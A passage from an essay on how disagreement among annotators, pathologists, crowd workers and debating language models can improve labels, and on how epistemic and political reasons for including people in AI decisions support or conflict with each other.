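| 4–1 | 388 | 28 | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 441 | 132 | 70.0% |

About four-fifths of the wrong labels come from 3–2 votes, so a company that kept the votes would know where to look for mistakes. Suppose it pays a specialist, who is right 95 per cent of the time, to relabel 441 items. If she relabels the 3–2 items, the whole set's accuracy rises from 84 to 95 per cent. If the company discarded the votes and must choose 441 items at random, accuracy rises only to 89 per cent.

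Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore go too far when they write that the epistemic benefits of disagreement "do not stem from aggregating isolated judgments". The five annotators never speak to one another, yet combining their votes makes the labels more accurate, and how the votes split provides higher-order evidence about which labels to trust.

Isolated votes are much less useful when annotators make the same mistake. Suppose all five annotators give the same wrong answer on one item in ten, while the other items are as before. Of 1,000 items, about 253 would get a unanimous vote, and 102 of those votes would be wrong. A unanimous label would then be right only 60 per cent of the time, less often than a 3–2 label. The company can't detect this from the votes alone, so it also needs to check some of the items on which everyone agreed.

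### Pathologists and breast biopsies

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) measured how often pathologists disagree. They asked 115 American pathologists each to diagnose 60 biopsies from a set of 240, using one slide per case. The possible diagnoses were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. The researchers compared the answers with a reference diagnosis from three leading specialists, who had each read every slide alone and then met to discuss the ones they disagreed on.

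The pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in 75 per cent of their readings. Agreement was 96 per cent for invasive cancer but only 48 per cent for atypia. For one slide with a reference diagnosis of atypia, nine of 27 pathologists chose benign tissue, 13 chose atypia and five chose carcinoma in situ. A woman may have unnecessary surgery if her pathologist overstates the problem, or miss the monitoring she needs if the pathologist understates it.

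Pathologists often knew when they were likely to disagree with the reference. They matched it in 81 per cent of the readings they rated as easier and 62 per cent of those they rated as difficult. A dataset that records only the diagnosis omits both these difficulty ratings and the disagreement among pathologists.

Two of the three specialists missed a tiny area of invasive cancer in a biopsy that otherwise showed carcinoma in situ. The third saw it, and the panel confirmed it at a meeting. A majority vote would have given the wrong reference diagnosis, and every pathologist in the study who spotted the invasion would have been marked wrong.

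Second opinions can help even without a meeting. *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, a study of Chinese laboratories that measured markers in breast cancer tissue, found that single readings agreed with the reference score 81 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for readings that included a second opinion.

It is harder to know whether the reference is right. The three specialists on Elmore and her colleagues' panel all gave the same initial diagnosis in only 75 per cent of cases. Elmore and colleagues also say there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than those of the other pathologists. Tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and pathologists divide that range into categories, so some disagreements about atypia are probably about where to draw the line. Research that followed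 patients could show which line is most useful. The low rate of agreement may also partly reflect the choice of cases. The researchers deliberately included many difficult ones, and AHRQ PSNet's *diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* notes that this may have exaggerated the error rate.

People who build AI systems inherit these uncertainties when they use expert diagnoses as labels. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* describes one way to preserve more of the experts' knowledge. Three pathologists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 240 digital slides and marked the regions that supported it, 428 in all. Anyone who doubts a label can check the marked regions for the diagnostic features.

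### Discussion as the standard for retinal images

Researchers at Google and their medical colleagues tested how an AI system's score changes when discussion replaces a majority vote (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*). The system detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists independently graded each image on a five-point scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication.

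Adjudication changed the majority grade of 113 out of 1,813 images, raising it for 97 and lowering it for 16. The majority vote had missed 25 (11.9 per cent) of the 210 images finally graded as moderate disease or worse. The three specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so at least one of them must have dissented on each of those 25. Under the same rule, they would not find a lesion that all three had overlooked.

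The specialists had disagreed for different reasons. Some had mistaken dust or marks from the camera lens for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Others had set the boundary between two grades differently, which they resolved by making the definitions more precise. The first kind of disagreement has a right answer that doesn't depend on the specialists, since dust is not a lesion. The second is closer to a choice of convention, although the task looks entirely objective.

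Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of the system against both standards. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that the system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it.

| System, detecting moderate or worse disease | Scored against majority vote | Scored against adjudicated consensus |
|---|---|---|
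| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with higher-resolution images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final version | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The second version put 2.2 per cent of such pairs in the wrong order when judged against the majority vote, and 4 per cent when judged against the adjudicated consensus. The difference disappeared for the final version, and some of the second version's difference may be chance, since there were only 210 diseased images.

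The choice of standard also affected which improvements the researchers could see. For detecting mild disease, sharper images raised the system's score only slightly when it was measured against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was measured against the consensus. This is probably because both the specialists and the earlier system often missed microaneurysms, which can be smaller than one pixel in a low-resolution image. Learning to find them doesn't raise a system's score if the people who set the test labels overlooked them.

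Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, so Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 3,737 of the 1.7 million images in their development set, about 0.22 per cent, and used these to choose the system's settings. They credit this small set with substantial improvements, but they also changed the system's design, image resolution and training data. They did not build an otherwise identical system with settings chosen using majority-vote labels, so the study gives much stronger evidence that adjudication improves testing than that it produces a better system.

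### Labellers who exchange reasons

Paying three retina specialists to talk is expensive, and most AI datasets depend on less specialised workers. In 2016, Ryan Drapeau and colleagues introduced MicroTalk, a system that let such workers argue briefly. Each worker answered a question, and some wrote a justification. The system then showed workers a justification for the opposite answer and let them reconsider.

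*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) compared this with live discussion. Its system, also called Cicero, paired workers who had given different answers and let them argue by instant message. The main task was to decide whether a sentence supported the claim that a person had lived in a certain place. The official rules made this harder than it sounds. Calling someone a national minister was enough to show that she had lived in that country, but calling someone a mayor was not enough to show that she had lived in the city.

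Live discussion raised the workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the MicroTalk method. The researchers reviewed the discussions and attributed 79 per cent of the changed answers to a convincing argument. Most of the other changes came from workers learning a rule they had misunderstood. On similar questions in the earlier research, accuracy levelled off at about 65 per cent when researchers combined votes, even if they gave more weight to workers who seemed reliable. Adding votes can't help much when most people get a question wrong, but discussion lets one worker who understands the rule explain it to the others.

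In word-association puzzles with seven to ten possible answers, live discussion raised accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent. This is limited evidence because only 12 workers took part, there was no comparison group, and the researchers had chosen puzzles with one clearly best answer.

Discussions took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, and the researchers paid 50 cents for each. Reading a justification and reconsidering took an average of 14 seconds, and they paid 5 cents for it. Someone with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer the smaller gain from reconsidering. Discussions would cost less if workers could reply when convenient, since much of the time was spent waiting for a partner, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

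Workers didn't clearly learn from the discussions either. On new questions that they answered alone, workers who had taken part in discussions scored 73.9 per cent, those who had read justifications scored 69.3, and those who had done neither scored 66.7. The differences were too uncertain to show an effect. Discussions of the main task were no more likely to end in the right answer when they were longer or when workers cited a rule.

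Discussion also needed preparation. In early trials, many conversations achieved little because one or both workers hadn't understood the instructions. The researchers therefore tested workers on the rules, rewrote the rules so that people could cite them by name, and trained workers to recognise a good justification. These rules served much the same purpose as Longino's public standards. They also made Cicero's main task resemble Wason's card puzzle, since a worker could often show her partner where he had gone wrong. Discussions about a borderline biopsy may be less productive.

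Chen and colleagues don't recommend argument for most labelling. They think people who need training data may do better to buy a larger number of imperfect labels, and that argument is worth its cost for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. This makes sense because a system can learn a general pattern despite scattered errors, whereas an error in a small test set lowers the score of every system that gets the item right.

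### Disagreement between models

Machine-learning researchers have also used disagreement between models for decades, often in tasks with a right answer. In 1992, H. Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed a method called query by committee. A developer trains several models on the same labelled examples, finds new examples on which they disagree, and asks for the correct labels.

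Suppose an engineer wants to find the lowest of 1,000 temperature settings at which a part fails. She has a committee of models, each with a different guess that fits the tests so far. If all the models predict the same result at some setting, testing it probably won't help her choose between their guesses. If half predict failure and half don't, the test will rule out half the guesses whatever the result. Ten such tests are enough to find the setting, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

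Developers also combine models into an ensemble, as Krause and colleagues did with ten versions of their retinal system. For numerical predictions, Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby showed in 1995 that the squared error of the average prediction equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions, which measures how much the models disagree. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 7 and 11. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Their average prediction is 9, and each model is 2 away from it, so the variance is 4. The squared error of the average prediction is therefore 5 − 4, or 1.

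But making models disagree more doesn't always help. If the first model predicted 1 instead of 7, the variance would rise to 25, but the average squared error would rise to 41, leaving a combined squared error of 16. Disagreement helps here when the models err in different directions without each becoming much less accurate.

As these methods show, machine-learning researchers have long understood that disagreement can be informative, but they mainly treat it as a number. They use query by committee to identify a useful question, then usually accept one person's answer as correct. When they average the predictions of an ensemble, they don't examine which member had the better grounds.

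### Debate compared with voting

Debate between language models seems closer to an exchange of reasons. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Researchers then usually take a majority vote, so an improvement over a single model could come from the vote alone.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers. It used seven sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic, and nine forms of debate, which varied the length of the debate and which copies could see one another's answers.

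| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine forms of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate sometimes made answers much less accurate. On arithmetic questions, one copy of Qwen was right 81 per cent of the time, and a vote of five copies was right 99 per cent of the time. When every copy could read all the others' answers, accuracy fell to 76 per cent after two rounds of debate and 67 per cent after three.

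Voting itself helped much less in some subjects, raising Qwen's accuracy on professional medicine by less than one percentage point. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), voting raised one model's accuracy from 58 to 97 per cent in arithmetic but only from 70 to 72 per cent in medicine. A plausible explanation is that copies of a model make different mistakes in arithmetic, which a vote can cancel, but share gaps in medical knowledge.

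Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why debate adds so little. They represent a model's belief as a tally of points for each answer. Suppose each of five copies has six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Each copy then receives all five answers, including its own, and adds a point for each. On average three answers are right and two are wrong, so the tally becomes nine to six, which is still 60 per cent. A particular debate may move the copies towards the right answer or away from it, but the average effect is zero. Because all the copies add the same points, their later mistakes are also more alike, and the final vote can correct fewer of them.

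This result depends on the assumption that the models, unlike the people who solved Wason's puzzle in groups, count answers without evaluating the reasons for them. Debate can still be worthwhile if participants are more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Choi and colleagues improved debate by helping correct answers persist from round to round, which fits this explanation.

Later tests mostly support their finding. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate among small language models beat a single model by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics and 6.6 on a broad set of exam questions. But each debate used nine answers, from three copies over three rounds, and debate had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent after the first exchange and did not improve in later rounds.

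*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. The researchers could use three initial votes to identify questions on which debate was safe, but not those on which it was useful. A split vote may show that an answer is doubtful without showing that discussion will improve it.

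The best way for debating models to reach a decision may also depend on the question. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that seeking consensus worked 2.8 per cent better for questions of knowledge, while voting worked 13.2 per cent better for reasoning. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) warns that debating models can also give way to a mistaken majority. Some researchers now try to make models check reasons more carefully. *When Debate Helps* (2026), for example, instructs each model to verify the others' answers before giving a new one.

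Most of this evidence comes from small models, and the two in Choi and colleagues' main comparison date from 2024, so stronger models may be better at recognising a good argument. The results are also weak evidence about human annotators, because copies of one model have the same training, while a pathologist may have seen a tiny invasion that her colleagues missed. Still, the results give anyone proposing a discussion a useful test, which is to compare it with an independent vote that uses the same resources.

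### A narrower charge of neglect

Fazelpour and Fleisher criticize AI researchers for treating disagreement as relevant mainly to subjective tasks, and for valuing it there for ethical or political reasons. Query by committee, ensembles and model debate are counterexamples, since researchers developed all three to get better answers. Fazelpour and Fleisher could reply that they mean disagreement between people. But Krause and colleagues studied such disagreement in an objective task, as did Chen and colleagues, and both groups valued it for improving accuracy.

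This evidence better supports the narrower criticism that, in tasks with a right answer, AI developers often discard how the human raters split and why, even though both could help them find that answer. Munir and colleagues' review suggests that this is common.

The case for keeping the votes is the stronger of the two, because a company that has paid for five labels can store all five at almost no extra cost. It should store the votes cast before any discussion. Three specialists who agree independently provide much better evidence than three who agree after one has persuaded the other two, and people using a dataset that contains only the final consensus can't tell which happened. Elmore and colleagues reported both their specialists' initial diagnoses and the agreed ones, so readers can judge how far the consensus depended on discussion.

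Collecting reasons costs more, and the evidence that it helps is limited to a few studies with trained participants and fairly clear rules. A developer can reasonably skip discussions about a million training images, since the money would probably achieve more elsewhere. Skipping them is much harder to justify for test sets, which are small enough to adjudicate. Researchers use test sets to decide which system is better, so a mistaken majority can lead them to choose the wrong one.

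Even this narrower charge needs a count of how often developers discard votes and reasons, which the review does not provide. Someone could settle the matter by sampling published datasets for objective tasks and checking how many include individual votes and how many include any of the raters' reasons.

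## How the epistemic case supports the political one, and where they conflict

When retina specialists disagree about whether a speck is dust or disease, the reason to value their disagreement is purely epistemic, because nobody has a political right to a say in the answer. Many other disputes about AI involve both kinds of reason. People who label hate speech, appeal against a deleted post or join a citizens' assembly may know something useful, and they may also have a right to a say. Organisers who work out what they hope to learn from these people can see more clearly what they owe them whether or not they learn it. But the two reasons often favour different people, different procedures and different tests of success.

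### Whom to ask about hate speech

Suppose a platform wants people to label posts about Travellers, a traditionally nomadic minority in Britain and Ireland. Some phrases look harmless to most readers but repeat old accusations that many Travellers recognise. The platform might recruit Travellers because they know more about such abuse, or because its rules affect them and they should have an equal say in those rules.

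If the platform wants the knowledge of people in a marginalised group, it can't choose annotators by membership alone, because people gain a standpoint only through shared reflection. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore warn that hiring more annotators from the group won't correct a dataset if those annotators have had no chance to develop the relevant expertise. The platform would still miss what the best-informed people know, and would wrongly believe it had solved the problem.

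If the platform wants to treat Travellers as equals, being a Traveller may be enough to earn a say in its rules. A Traveller who has never thought much about prejudice has to live with those rules just as a campaigner does, and she doesn't lose her claim to a say by scoring badly on a test. Most of the practical decisions depend on whether the platform's reason for including Travellers is political or epistemic.

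| Decision | Recruiting people for their knowledge | Including people as equals |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone who has worked with Travellers to understand and resist such abuse, including some outsiders | Any Traveller whom the rules affect |
| How to choose | A test on difficult posts, or advice from advocacy groups | A lottery or election open to the whole group |
| How many | Enough to cover the relevant knowledge | Enough to give the group real influence |
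| What to do if someone often misreads posts | Train or replace her | Help her, but let her keep her place |

Projects often mix the epistemic and political cases. For *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), researchers hired six annotators, all native speakers of Río de la Plata Spanish. Four belonged to groups targeted by hate speech, and two were activists in organisations connected with such groups. Candidates also took a paid test in which they read the guidelines and labelled comments on ten articles. The test and the activists' experience are good epistemic credentials. But all six were highly educated, so they would make a poor panel if the aim were to give everyone affected an equal say.

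*Subjective Isms?* (2024) ties knowledge much more closely to group membership. It reads standpoint theory as implying that annotators are largely competent only within their own lived experience, whatever their training. As evidence, it cites a 2021 study by Larimore and colleagues, which found white annotators far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. If a developer knows nothing else about the candidates, a difference between group averages is a good reason to recruit Black annotators. It doesn't show that every member of the group has the ability or that no outsider can acquire it, and both claims contradict the achievement thesis.

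*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends recruiting annotators with an insider's perspective if they will apply their own idea of hate. Their identity matters less if they follow a precise codebook. But if the people who write the codebook don't recognise an old accusation against Travellers, even careful annotators will miss it. These people also decide what counts as hate, which is the decision in which Travellers have the strongest claim to take part. The epistemic and political reasons therefore both support involving Travellers before the labelling starts.

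*Activating the Annotator* (October 2026) is a study design that could help separate the effect of belonging to a group from the effect of reflecting on that experience. It uses ambiguous posts, without slurs or threats, that someone with direct experience of the targeted group would plausibly understand differently from someone without it. Annotators rate how harmful each post is, explain their rating in at least 50 words, and say how relevant their identity or experience felt. Some describe their background before they start, while a control group does so only afterwards. Because the researchers chose posts on which background is most likely to matter, they treat any effect as an upper bound for ordinary posts. Asking people to reflect on their experience brings them closer to a standpoint than asking them to tick a box for ethnicity, though they still reflect alone.

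The epistemic and political reasons can also favour different people from the same group. The community leaders and advocates whom Fazelpour and Fleisher would consult may know most about anti-Traveller abuse, but other Travellers may never have chosen them as representatives, and may disagree with them about how much speech a platform should remove. If the platform has only one place to fill, it has to choose between the best-informed candidate and the one with the best claim to speak for the group. If it has more places, it could ask advocates to explain difficult phrases, and let a panel of Travellers and other users, chosen by lottery, help decide how cautious the rules should be.

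### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Organisations may make such decisions if they need them for a contract or have the person's explicit consent. In these cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

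Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a similar right in the United States. They model it on due process, the legal principle that people should get a fair procedure before or after an authority makes an important decision about them. American proposals had mostly focused on regulating whole systems in advance, for example through audits, and Kaminski and Urban want to add an individual right.

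Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its software matched her to a debtor with the same name. An auditor might find that the software is wrong about 3 per cent of applicants without learning that she is one of them. She knows that the debt isn't hers, so letting her object makes the decision more accurate. It also respects her dignity. The bank has made an important decision about her life, and it must explain that decision and listen to her reply if it is to treat her as someone who can understand and answer reasons.

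The reason of dignity still applies when the software was right and everybody knows it. A woman who does owe the money may ask why the bank refused her and whether it considered her recent repayments. The bank may have nothing to learn from her, but it would treat her badly if it refused her without explaining why or giving her a chance to reply.

The epistemic case gives the bank a reason to do more than dignity requires. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. If the bank corrects only this woman's record, it has respected her but may go on confusing other customers with debtors. To get the full epistemic benefit, it also has to record why her appeal succeeded and look for similar cases.

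Dignity also requires things that accuracy doesn't. If a second program could review refusals more accurately than the bank's staff, someone who cared only about accuracy would let it decide every appeal. That wouldn't satisfy Article 22(3), which gives people a right to human intervention. Accuracy and dignity both support giving people an explanation, since they can't correct a mistake or answer an argument they don't know about. In one case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

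### What successful appeals show

Social media users in the EU can appeal under a different law, the Digital Services Act, either to the platform itself or to an independent body. According to the European Commission, users challenged more than 16 million removals by Meta and TikTok in the second half of 2024, and the platforms reversed 35 per cent of them. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

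Neither percentage is the platforms' error rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal against 100,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 35,000. If all those reversals are correct, at least 3.5 per cent of the removals were mistakes. The other 900,000 removals could include almost no mistakes or a great many. People are more likely to appeal when they think they will win, so the decisions they appeal tend to be worse than the rest. But some people with a good case don't know how to appeal or don't think it is worth the trouble. To estimate the overall error rate, the platform would have to review a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

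In some reversals, the second reviewer may be reading a vague rule more leniently rather than correcting a mistake, much as two pathologists may draw the line between benign and atypical tissue in different places. The independent bodies' figure also comes from a small number of persistent users. Platforms don't have to follow these bodies' decisions, so they don't always restore a post after its removal is "overturned".

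The figures do show that the platforms reversed more than five million of their own removals when asked to review them. Most of those removals would probably have stood if nobody had complained, so accuracy is a reason to support a right to appeal.

The figures are much weaker evidence about dignity. A platform that reverses only 2 per cent of appeals may have made good initial decisions and may explain every refusal carefully, while another could reverse half of its appeals with a form letter that gives no reasons. To study dignity, researchers would need to ask the people who lost whether they understood the decision and whether anyone answered their objections. Preventing domination, which is Pettit's purpose, also depends partly on whether the reviewers are independent and can make the platform change its decision.

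When reviewers are scarce, accuracy and dignity can conflict. Suppose a platform has enough reviewers for 1,000 reviews, and 35 per cent of appealed removals are mistaken. Its software can identify other doubtful removals that nobody has appealed, half of which are mistaken. Reviewing only appeals would correct 350 mistakes, while reviewing only the doubtful removals would correct 500 but deny a hearing to everyone who asked for one. The platform should probably hear the appeals first, since those people have a claim on its attention, but the 150 additional mistakes this would leave uncorrected are a good reason to hire more reviewers.

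### A machine that drafts agreements

While the appeals process lets individuals object to a decision, researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to help groups agree on one. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a system that drafts statements for divided groups to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who, as they read him, proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

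Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and returned the top drafts. The participants ranked these themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked a set of revised statements.

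To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and trained one member of each to write statements for the others. The mediators could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent.

In other groups, which went through the whole procedure, agreement rose by about eight percentage points. Agreement here means the gap in size between the two sides, so a group that divides 80 to 20 scores 60. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together.

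These results matter politically if the aim is a compromise that people can live with. Dissenters also had some influence on the text. They made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the round of criticism. However, outside raters saw no clear difference between the machine and the human mediators in how well they included the minority's view or how fairly they summarised the group's opinions.

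*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later defence of the approach, says that designers could give minorities more weight by changing how the system combines rankings. It also notes that although the system counts every predicted vote equally, it may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Participants can correct some of these mistakes when they rank the drafts themselves, but they can rank only the drafts that the system has already selected.

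Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the participants never argue with one another. They write and rank in private, so nobody has to answer anyone else's objection. They also didn't choose the questions. A language model generated them from the designers' examples, and the designers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández accepts that groups could use the system on questions of their own, but the participants would still not argue with one another. This is both a political and an epistemic loss, because people who answer each other's objections show respect and may also learn something.

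Palomo Hernández also argues that the design makes agreement necessary. That overstates what happened in the experiments, since more than 60 per cent of the groups in the set described above were still divided at the end. Tessler and colleagues add that a statement can report a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". But the system still selects drafts by how much endorsement they are likely to get, and a vague draft may please more people than one that states the conflict precisely.

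Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, argues that making agreement the goal settles a question in advance that democracy should leave open. She contrasts the Habermas Machine with a chatbot that a new Japanese party, Team Mirai, used before an election in 2026. Voters used the chatbot to send the party more than 6,000 suggestions, and the party learned that a significant minority doubted a popular proposal to cut the consumption tax. The party decided to represent that minority, and won 11 seats. The chatbot helped put a disagreement before voters, who could then judge the party's position.

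The contrast depends partly on how people use each system. A parliament could treat a statement from the Habermas Machine as one piece of evidence and then debate the question. Wichers's objection is much more serious if officials treat the statement as the public's decision. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) suggests a useful safeguard: participants should be able to trace how the system represented their contributions, and to contest and change the result.

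The epistemic case for the machine is weaker, because the system doesn't check facts and the experiments measured endorsement and changes of opinion rather than whether people ended up better informed. The researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, but left out the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the number of people in prison, and from 39 to 51 per cent for making asylum easier to obtain. Participants may have changed their minds because they heard good arguments or because they found the statements persuasive for other reasons.

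Participants' own reports are also hard to interpret. In about 67 per cent of cases, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did, yet in 60 per cent of cases they said their view hadn't changed. So in at least 27 per cent of cases, a participant preferred the group statement without reporting a change of view. The machine may have expressed their view better than they had, or it may have written something vague enough for people with different views to accept.

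*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the result "underdetermined" for a similar reason, and judges deliberation's success by its epistemic effect rather than by participants' satisfaction. Someone who values deliberation as a way to keep the peace can reject that standard, but can't then cite the growing agreement as evidence that the groups found better answers.

Researchers could test the epistemic claim with a hidden profile, like the one in which students chose a pilot. They would give each participant different facts about a question with a known answer, and give the decisive fact to a lone dissenter. If the group's statement included that fact and the others changed their minds because of it, the machine would have helped them learn. But a statement could give the dissenter's position its full weight and still omit the decisive fact.

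### What equal votes cost

The Habermas Machine gives every participant's ranking equal weight. This seems fair, but it can make a group less accurate when some members are much more reliable than others. Fazelpour and Fleisher mention weighting by reliability as one way to combine divided judgements.

Suppose three people vote on whether posts are threats. One is right 90 per cent of the time, and the others are each right 60 per cent of the time. They err independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. With equal votes, the majority is right if the best rater and at least one other are right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756. It is also right if the best rater is wrong and both others are right, which adds 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036. The majority is therefore right 79.2 per cent of the time.

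The best weights depend on each person's odds of being right, which are 9 to 1 for the best rater and 1.5 to 1 for each of the others. If both others disagree with her, their combined odds are only 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, so the group should still follow her. Votes weighted by reliability are therefore right 90 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy of the three raters | Equal votes | Weighted votes | Extra mistakes per 1,000 posts with equal votes |
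|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 79.2% | 90% | 108 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 69.6% | 70% | 4 |

In both rows, the weighted vote gives the best rater complete control. With three voters and two options, ties aside, either one person outweighs the other two together or any two can outvote the third, which is the same as giving them equal votes. Giving up equality here therefore means that two of the three people can never affect the result.

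When the best rater is right only 70 per cent of the time, this is a lot to give up for four fewer mistakes in a thousand. The gain also depends on the company picking the right rater. If it picks one of the others, accuracy falls to 60 per cent, so weighting is worse on average than equal votes when the chance of a wrong pick is more than 4 per cent. If the company tests each rater on 100 posts and picks the highest scorer, it will be wrong about one time in eight, so it would do better to let everyone vote equally.

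When the best rater is right 90 per cent of the time, using equal votes instead of relying on that rater roughly doubles the number of mistakes, from 100 to 208 in every thousand. Some of those mistakes could leave people exposed to real threats. Equal votes would be more accurate only if the company chose the wrong rater more than 36 per cent of the time.

Whether equality is worth this loss depends on who the raters are. If the company hired them to apply a rule, it owes them fair pay and decent treatment, but probably not equal influence over each label. The people who post or receive the messages are the ones with a political claim. If the three raters instead sit on a panel that represents those people, giving one rater complete control would leave the other two with no influence over the labels.

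Mill faced a similar problem in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he proposed giving better-educated citizens extra votes, but never so many that they could outweigh everyone else. Extra votes can make a difference within that limit in a large electorate but not in a group of three, where the limit would therefore require equal votes.

The company could also try to make the other two raters more accurate, perhaps by having the best rater explain what she notices in difficult posts. If both reached 75 per cent and all three still erred independently, equal votes would be right 90 per cent of the time, as often as the best rater alone. Discussion may also lead all three to make the same mistakes, so the company should check the results. Where training works, the company can keep everyone's vote equal and lose less accuracy.

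### The charge of using people

Choosing or weighting people by what they contribute to knowledge can suggest that their place depends on their usefulness. Organisations often give this impression when they explain why they want diversity. The researchers Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan examined the public reasons that the 500 largest American companies gave for valuing diversity. About 80 per cent made a "business case", saying that diversity improves performance, while fewer than 5 per cent appealed to fairness.

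Georgeac and Rattan then ran experiments with more than 2,500 people, including LGBTQ+ professionals, women in science and technology, and Black students. Participants read a possible employer's statement about valuing diversity. LGBTQ+ participants who read a business case for diversity expected to feel 11 per cent less belonging than those who read a fairness case, and were 16 per cent more worried about stereotyping. The fairness case also had drawbacks, and people responded best when the company said that it valued diversity without giving a reason.

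In a related 2021 study of American universities, Jordan Starck, Stacey Sinclair and Nicole Shelton compared "instrumental" reasons for diversity, such as its educational benefits, with moral reasons such as justice. Across six experiments, they found that instrumental reasons matched the preferences of White Americans but not those of Black Americans. Parents and admissions staff also expected Black students to do worse at universities that gave instrumental reasons. Instrumental reasons were more common than moral ones on real university websites, and universities that used them more tended to have larger gaps between White and Black students' graduation rates, especially if they rarely gave moral reasons.

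The link with graduation rates doesn't show that a website's wording holds students back, because universities that describe diversity differently may differ in many other ways. Georgeac and Rattan's experiments are better evidence about cause, but they measured reactions to a short statement from an employer, not to working there. A business case also concerns profit rather than knowledge, but the universities' appeal to educational benefits is closer to an epistemic reason, and it drew a similar response.

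Neither study shows that the epistemic reason is false. People can learn from colleagues with different experience even if those colleagues dislike hearing that this is why they were hired. The organisation might avoid the offence by not mentioning the reason, but that would be dishonest if it had no other. The more serious problem is that people who are included because they are useful can lose their place when the evidence changes. Wallrich and colleagues found only a tiny average link between team diversity and performance. If that link were the only reason to include people, many of them would have a very weak claim to be included.

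One reply is to use the political reason to decide who takes part and the epistemic reason to decide how the group deliberates. Travellers would have places on the panel for the platform's rules because the rules affect them, even if they had no special insight to offer. The organisers would then use research about knowledge to plan the meetings. They might ask members to write down their views before anyone speaks, so that nobody follows the first speaker. They might ask for reasons as well as votes, and consult people who know a particular phrase before the panel decides what it means.

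This division also protects people from being expected to speak for their whole group. A Traveller on the panel can say that she doesn't recognise a phrase, or that she finds a supposedly offensive joke funny, without giving anyone grounds to replace her. Her answer may be useful because she doesn't have to prove her worth by finding offence.

The reply works less well when deciding how to use a member's opinions also determines how much influence she has. If the others listen politely but ignore her because of her low reliability score, she has a place on the panel but no power. She needs influence that doesn't depend on what the others think of her judgement, such as an equal vote on the final rules or a right to challenge how the panel scored her. The panel can still give more weight to reliable members on narrower questions, such as what a phrase usually means, as long as she can dispute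 which questions count as narrow.
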